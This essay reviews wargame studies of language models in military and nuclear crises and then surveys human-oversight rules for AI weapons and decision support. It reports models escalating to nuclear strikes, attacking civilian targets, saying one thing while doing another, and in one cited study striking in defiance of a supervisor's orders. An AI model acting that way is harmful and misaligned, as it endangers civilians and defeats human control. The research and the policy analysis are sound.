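Researchers can't rerun a real crisis to test an AI adviser, so they have tested language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of a model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose daily from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models and ran each scenario ten times.

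All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear strikes made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight countries took hundreds of actions per game between them, so there were 1.2 strikes per game on average. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

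In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine.

The models did not respond to their instructions as people would. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives ranked higher, which might explain some of the increase, but a human staff officer would probably not have taken the list as a reason to fire.

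### What later models do

Developers have long since replaced those models, so the 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Later models have not consistently been more peaceful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that defied a supervisor's orders.

Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to measure legal and moral risk. All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A government that tested a model only on the start of a crisis could underestimate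 how much civilian harm the model would tolerate later.

In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because a random accident built into the simulation made a model's choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

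Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. It rarely used nuclear weapons without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one situation may be dangerously aggressive in another.

The rules of the game partly explain why the models were so aggressive. On each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A concession would therefore usually lose territory. In a real crisis, a small concession can give the other leader a way to stop without humiliation, which is hard to represent in a score for territory.

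### From playing a leader to advising one

Two studies from August 2026 asked models for advice instead of putting them in charge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

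The advice depended on the country. On average across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% for the United States. The difference is not necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, which the models often took into account.

The differences between answers to identical requests are harder to defend. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat two times out of five, a president who asks once has a 40% chance of receiving that advice and cannot tell that the next answer might be different. Asking the same question several times would at least reveal the disagreement, with very little extra effort.

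*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power on its last move against a country that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and said that the nuclear power's leaders expected to win. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch when its side was level or ahead, but did so 90% of the time when it was losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs when its side was certain to win anyway.

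The language the model reasoned in seems to affect its advice more than the language of the question does, and a president using such a system would be unlikely to ask which language it had used. With the question in English, Sonnet recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Moral drawbacks also came up more often when it reasoned in Japanese.

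GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a leader | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Play a leader | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on a final move, with no risk of retaliation | 100% of answers |

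A game offers many chances to use a weapon, so games will tend to produce higher figures than single answers. But the top and bottom rows both describe single pieces of advice, and they differ more than any other two results except the top row and the games with a deadline. Whether the model plays a leader or advises one evidently matters less than the instructions, the options and the rewards. A government can't use a published score for the underlying model to learn how its own system will advise. It has to test the system with the instructions, documents and tools that its staff will use.

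Games in which models play leaders give more direct evidence of how well the models predict an opponent. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models' forecasts were often accurate. But in two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. An adviser that relies on a rival's behaviour in earlier, less desperate situations could make the same mistake.

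None of these experiments measured what a human leader would do with the advice. The officer cadets described earlier rejected most wrong advice about aircraft, but they could see the aircraft. A president can't check advice about a rival's intentions by looking. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders facing a mass of complex information may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. Nobody has tested this with current or former leaders. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models decide together, and for experts to answer the same scenarios as the models to provide a human standard for comparison.

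### What a machine adviser could add

The main argument for these tools is that leaders already receive more information than they can absorb. Supporters quoted by Drinkall expect AI to analyse more of it, reduce the mental burden on decision-makers and help governments keep up with fast-moving threats. Human advisers also tire, defend their own departments and sometimes tell a leader what he or she wants to hear. (Language models can be sycophantic too, so replacing the adviser might not cure this.)

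Faster analysis could help leaders avoid rushing to judgement if they use the time saved to consult and check. If software sorts 400 reports in a minute, the staff who would have spent an hour on them can telephone allies or look for an innocent explanation. Leaders may instead use the time to act sooner, as commanders reportedly did in the first hours of the war with Iran. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* warns that the models' speed and lack of emotion can be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders often need to see the situation as their opponent does, consider costs that aren't material, and give tempers time to cool.

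A model might also suggest an option that everyone in the room has overlooked. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A president whose generals have offered only a strike or a retreat might find such a proposal useful. Advisers can debate the proposal on its merits, so how the software arrived at it matters little. But they couldn't test it in a simulator, as grid operators do with their plans, because nobody can calculate how the rival will respond.

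Leaders could also ask the software to argue against its own assessment. In the example of the missile units, it might respond that the units could be leaving for an exercise, and that a real attack would probably also require fuel convoys and cancelled leave. Staff could then look for the convoys. Having one model imitate several advisers may work less well. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated experts hardly disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues described their discussions as having a "farcical harmony".

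Payne proposes using models to explore thousands of imaginary crises before a real one happens. This is probably safer than using them for advice during a crisis, because experts would have months to find out where the models reason differently from people. The results could still mislead a government that took them as forecasts.

### Connecting the machine to the people who use it

A good model can give bad advice if the people using it misunderstand its output. For example, a developer might define "attack" as any armed incident, while a president who reads "attack 80% likely" imagines an invasion. They may never notice the difference during the crisis.

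Müller and colleagues argue that preventing such misunderstandings is the job of integrators, the people who fit a system into an organisation. Integrators tell developers what leaders need and explain to leaders what the system can and can't do. If they do this badly, people tend to blame the developer for a design fault or the user for an error, when the cause may be how the organisation connected the two.

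Wartime encryption shows how a technically strong tool can fail this way. In 1942, the Japanese navy repeatedly used the codeword "AF" for a place it planned to attack. American codebreakers suspected it meant Midway, so they sent out a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then sent a message that AF was short of water, which confirmed the target. Müller and colleagues think that better training could have led the Japanese to use several codewords for each place.

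Integrating an AI adviser on war is harder still, because its users often can't specify what they want beyond good advice. Müller and colleagues recommend involving integrators from the first discussions between political and military leaders, testing the system rigorously, and training its users to interpret the results. They also recommend a plan for shutting it down in an emergency. In a crisis room, that plan requires keeping enough human analysts to do the work without the system, since a government can't easily hire them after it fails.

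### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep humans in control concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision and called for prudence in developing military AI. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have now made such a commitment in some form, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states that have not. In 2023, two members of the US Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would legally require human oversight.

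These commitments are valuable because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which some governments might otherwise be tempted to build. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less control over whether to carry it out.

But the Biden–Xi statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit how much AI may contribute to the warnings and analysis behind that decision. A president could keep the promise while relying on software to detect an attack, estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the possible responses and predict the result of each. The Soviet system of 1983 would have met the same standard even without Petrov, because the country's leaders would still have made the final decision, but they would have had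 to make it without his warning that the alarm was probably false.

A more demanding agreement could require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before an alarm reaches a leader as a confirmed attack, or require briefings to identify which conclusions came from software. Each government could adopt such rules for itself. Checking that a rival had done so would be much harder, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software analysts use to write briefings.

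## Rules that require a human

The nuclear commitments leave the final decision to a person but set no standard for how well that person must understand it. Other rules on human oversight go further, but it is unclear whether they forbid a case like the following. An officer opens a recommended target on a screen, sees a location, a short description and a confidence score, and approves the strike after 30 seconds. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, and the text that came out of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons might each apply, but none clearly forbids the approval.

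### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The developer must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

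Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological effect, but it aims only to make overseers aware of it. In Skitka's flight-simulator study, a warning of this kind reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The article also warns only about excessive reliance, not algorithm aversion, though an overseer who habitually rejects sound advice may harm people too.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and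 asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

Suppose that each checker catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, that they err independently, and that either can block a match. Together they catch 84% of the false matches (1 − 0.4²) and reject 9.75% of the true ones (1 − 0.95²). The ratio of the catch rate to the wrongful rejection rate (*c*/*s*) falls from 12 to 8.6, so adding the second checker makes sense mainly where a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed suspect. The gain also depends on the two people checking "separately". Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals.

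The Act does not cover the officer's strike, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Civilian developers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

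A civilian equivalent of the officer would be a border guard who takes 30 seconds to follow a recommendation to refuse someone entry. Article 14 sets no minimum time, so her speed alone would not be a breach. If her screen showed only "refuse, 87%", the developer would probably have failed to let her interpret the output. If it showed the whole file but her agency expected 120 decisions an hour, the agency would be at fault. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

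### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

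The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and need not mean manual control of each shot. A captain who switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles has judged when, where and why to use it, even if the computer then picks which missiles to hit. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive relies on testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

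The directive barely covers decision-support systems. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that gives planners a list of targets for separate aircraft or missiles. A weapon that suggests targets to its operator counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review, the directive's strictest procedure. Human approval can therefore exempt a weapon from that review, but the directive does not require any test of whether the person approving checks anything.

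The officer would probably comply. If analysts had spent weeks on the target, half a minute might be enough for him to confirm that nothing had changed. If nobody had vetted it, the stronger objection would come from the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. That duty applies whatever software an army uses, and the directive repeats the general obligation to follow the law of war.

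On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending and recommends tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change. It would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring recommendation software under the directive for the first time.

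### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling Text* of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

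Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, lists the draft's requirements for control at that time. A responsible chain of command had to oversee the weapon so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful. The draft provided for limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Only a person could change the mission, and someone had to be able to deactivate the weapon. None of these conditions set a minimum time for a person to think.

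During that session, the phrase became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, presumably because "control" alone might include control by a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because it read the text as meaning that humans exercise the control.

Governments that agreed to the phrase disagree on what it requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked them whether someone must always exercise control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether control beforehand can be enough. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 that the wording created no new legal standard and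 did not require constant, direct human control. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes. Both statements are in the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The report covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The officer's approval is an intervention, so a weapon that cannot fire without it falls outside the definition, even if he looked at very little before approving.

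The definition may still cover a system that is waiting for approval but could attack without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode could count as autonomous, because a change of mode would let it fire by itself. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition might also include parts of a network, such as sensors and analytical software, simply because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. Recommendation software might therefore fall within the definition if an army connected it to armed drones, even if officers still approved each strike.

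None of this is binding. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. A five-day CCW conference in Geneva that November had to decide whether to do so, and any one state could block agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support and lost its content clause by clause. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

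On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status undecided. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) does too. Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could veto it, though the states that blocked a treaty at the conference would probably not join.

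### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments failed to agree on a rule, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose one by contract. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but the contract still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

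Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

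Anthropic went to two courts because the government had used two legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The judges were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, so the ruling does not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

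Amodei had said publicly that today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. But a model that is too unreliable to choose targets alone is also too unreliable to choose them for an officer who approves everything. The bombing of Iran began two days after Anthropic's refusal, with Claude working inside Maven and people approving every target. The two prohibitions, as the court described them, would not stop Claude from ranking targets for someone who approves each in 30 seconds.

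Anthropic could answer that a supplier needs a rule it can define and check. Whether a weapon can fire without approval depends on its design, while the quality of an approval depends on staffing and orders that a software company never sees. An approval step also gives an officer who has doubts a chance to refuse, and lets an army add a better check later. These are good reasons to have the rule, but they don't guarantee that every permitted use is safe, and a supplier could also ask a customer to test its reviewers.

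The Pentagon argues that an elected government, subject to the law, should decide how its forces fight. This is a serious argument, since few people would want a contractor's terms of service to determine military policy. It would be stronger if the law were more specific about what a human check must achieve.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and found little reason in existing research to think that people can do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

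A welfare office might want to buy software known to accuse innocent people of fraud. The error rate would be the main objection if nobody reviewed the software's decisions, but with a human reviewer the office can describe the software as mere advice. When an innocent family loses its benefits, the office can blame the caseworker who clicked "approve", although managers chose the software and gave her 200 cases a day. The captain of the USS John S. McCain faced homicide charges in a similar case, where his responsibility exceeded his control.

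Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The best argument for requiring a human reviewer is that a poor check may still be much better than none. In Michigan, MIDAS's fraud accusations were wrong less than half as often when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways, but a state that abolished its reviewers because they made mistakes could well have accused far more innocent people. A reviewer can also reduce the total harm even while lowering accuracy.

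This reply doesn't refute Green's proposal, since he was not asking agencies to remove their reviewers. If Michigan had been required to test MIDAS with reviewers in place, the finding that 44% of accusations were still wrong should have stopped the launch. The proposal is harder to apply to an army, which won't publish its targeting methods for comment. But an army could still require the evidence internally, or show it to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret.

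### Control at the moment of attack, or before it

Campaigners for meaningful human control want the person who authorises force to have enough information, time and authority to make a real decision. The officer meets this standard only if he could see the evidence behind the recommendation and was free to reject it. The campaigners' position is the only one discussed here that directly rules out approval without looking. Stop Killer Robots also treats automation bias as a threat to such control and welcomed a draft UN provision on preventing it.

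Some attacks leave no time for a human to make an informed decision. If a ship has 20 seconds to stop a dozen missiles, a sailor who must approve each interception will either press the button without thinking or let some through. The requirement for "enough" time and information is also vague, because "enough" could mean almost anything. Governments have agreed on words such as "control" partly because each can interpret them as it likes.

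The alternative is to exercise judgement earlier. Engineers, testers, lawyers and commanders can spend months deciding what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and then let it act without live approval. A ship's defences might fire only at objects that fly low and faster than any airliner, within a few kilometres of the hull, during an alert the captain has declared. People have then made every important choice calmly and in advance. This may well be safer than relying on a tired sailor to approve each shot, because the effort goes into raising the system's own accuracy, *a*.

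Limits set beforehand can also reduce the damage from a mistake that nobody foresaw. Suppose a system misclassifies one type of friendly aircraft every time, and 40 are due to fly past that night. Without a limit, the system might attack all 40. If it must stop after two engagements until a person renews its permission, that person will probably learn what went wrong before renewing it. The UN draft's limit on the number of engagements would work this way.

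But designers can only judge the situations they imagine. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also worked in advance and without pressure, yet a landing Tornado met those criteria. Tests have the same weakness because they cover the war that planners expect. No one may be held responsible, either, because hundreds of people contribute to a design and each can blame somebody else.

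The better place for judgement depends on who has the relevant information, and when. A sailor could learn very little in 20 seconds that would improve on a well-tested rule for incoming missiles over open sea. The opposite holds for buildings, because their use changes. The judgement about the site in Minab was years old, and somebody could have found the missing fact on the day.

### Duties that an inspector could measure

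*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a dilemma for regulators. A checklist is easy to apply, but a system can have a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias and still have ineffective reviewers. Testing whether the reviewers catch errors takes far more work, and the result may not hold for another office or a later version of the software. Rules could still require organisations to collect several figures routinely.

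The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It can mislead when taken alone. Imagine two officers who each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Right ones rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
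| Errors that get through | 20 | 90 |

Both officers have an override rate of 10%, but Officer B's rejections are no better than random. Requiring a particular override rate would therefore be a mistake, because an officer could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

A very low rate is much more informative. The override rate *r* consists of the errors caught and the right answers spoiled, so *r* = (1 − *a*)*c* + *as*. The second term cannot be negative, which means that

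*c* ≤ *r*/(1 − *a*)

If an audit has found that a system is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewers reject 1% of its recommendations, the reviewers catch at most a tenth of its errors. An inspector could work this out from those two rates without reopening any cases.

Software can also record how long each decision takes and which evidence the reviewer opens. If an officer approves 40 targets in 20 minutes and never opens an image, it is clear without an experiment that he isn't checking them. A legal minimum time would be easy to evade, because he could leave each file open without reading it. The recorded times are more useful for comparing how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds. If reviewers caught 20% of known errors when they spent 30 seconds on a decision and 60% when they spent three minutes, a regulator would have grounds for a time standard, which none of the three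 sets of rules provides.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, an inspector has to plant wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, among the real ones. Airports already insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage for this purpose. The seeded errors have to resemble those the system makes. People checking the emissions tables caught garbled numbers far more often than broken counting rules, so an organisation that planted only garbled numbers would greatly overrate its reviewers. Seeded errors must also be rare, because people miss rare errors more often.

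Each officer sees few planted errors, so individual results are imprecise. If an officer catches 12 of 20, his true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Pooling 500 planted errors across 25 similar officers narrows the margin to about four percentage points either way, which is precise enough to judge the unit. Armies should run such tests in exercises, or on planning systems with no connection to a weapon, because a missed planted target could lead to a real strike that kills someone.

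Seeding measures *c*. To estimate *s*, an inspector also has to have specialists with more time check how many of a sample of rejected recommendations were right. The law could require both figures without setting a pass mark for every use. The European requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system would be a natural basis for this, and the Pentagon could examine its own results during the yearly review of Directive 3000.09. Rival states would find it much harder to verify each other's figures, because they would have to open their targeting records to each other.

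A reviewer's authority to refuse is the hardest condition to measure, because an officer may have it on paper but know that using it would be unwise. Inspectors could record how often and how quickly superiors reverse refusals, and whether they cite new evidence. They could also survey officers anonymously about what they would expect to happen if they rejected ten targets in a row.
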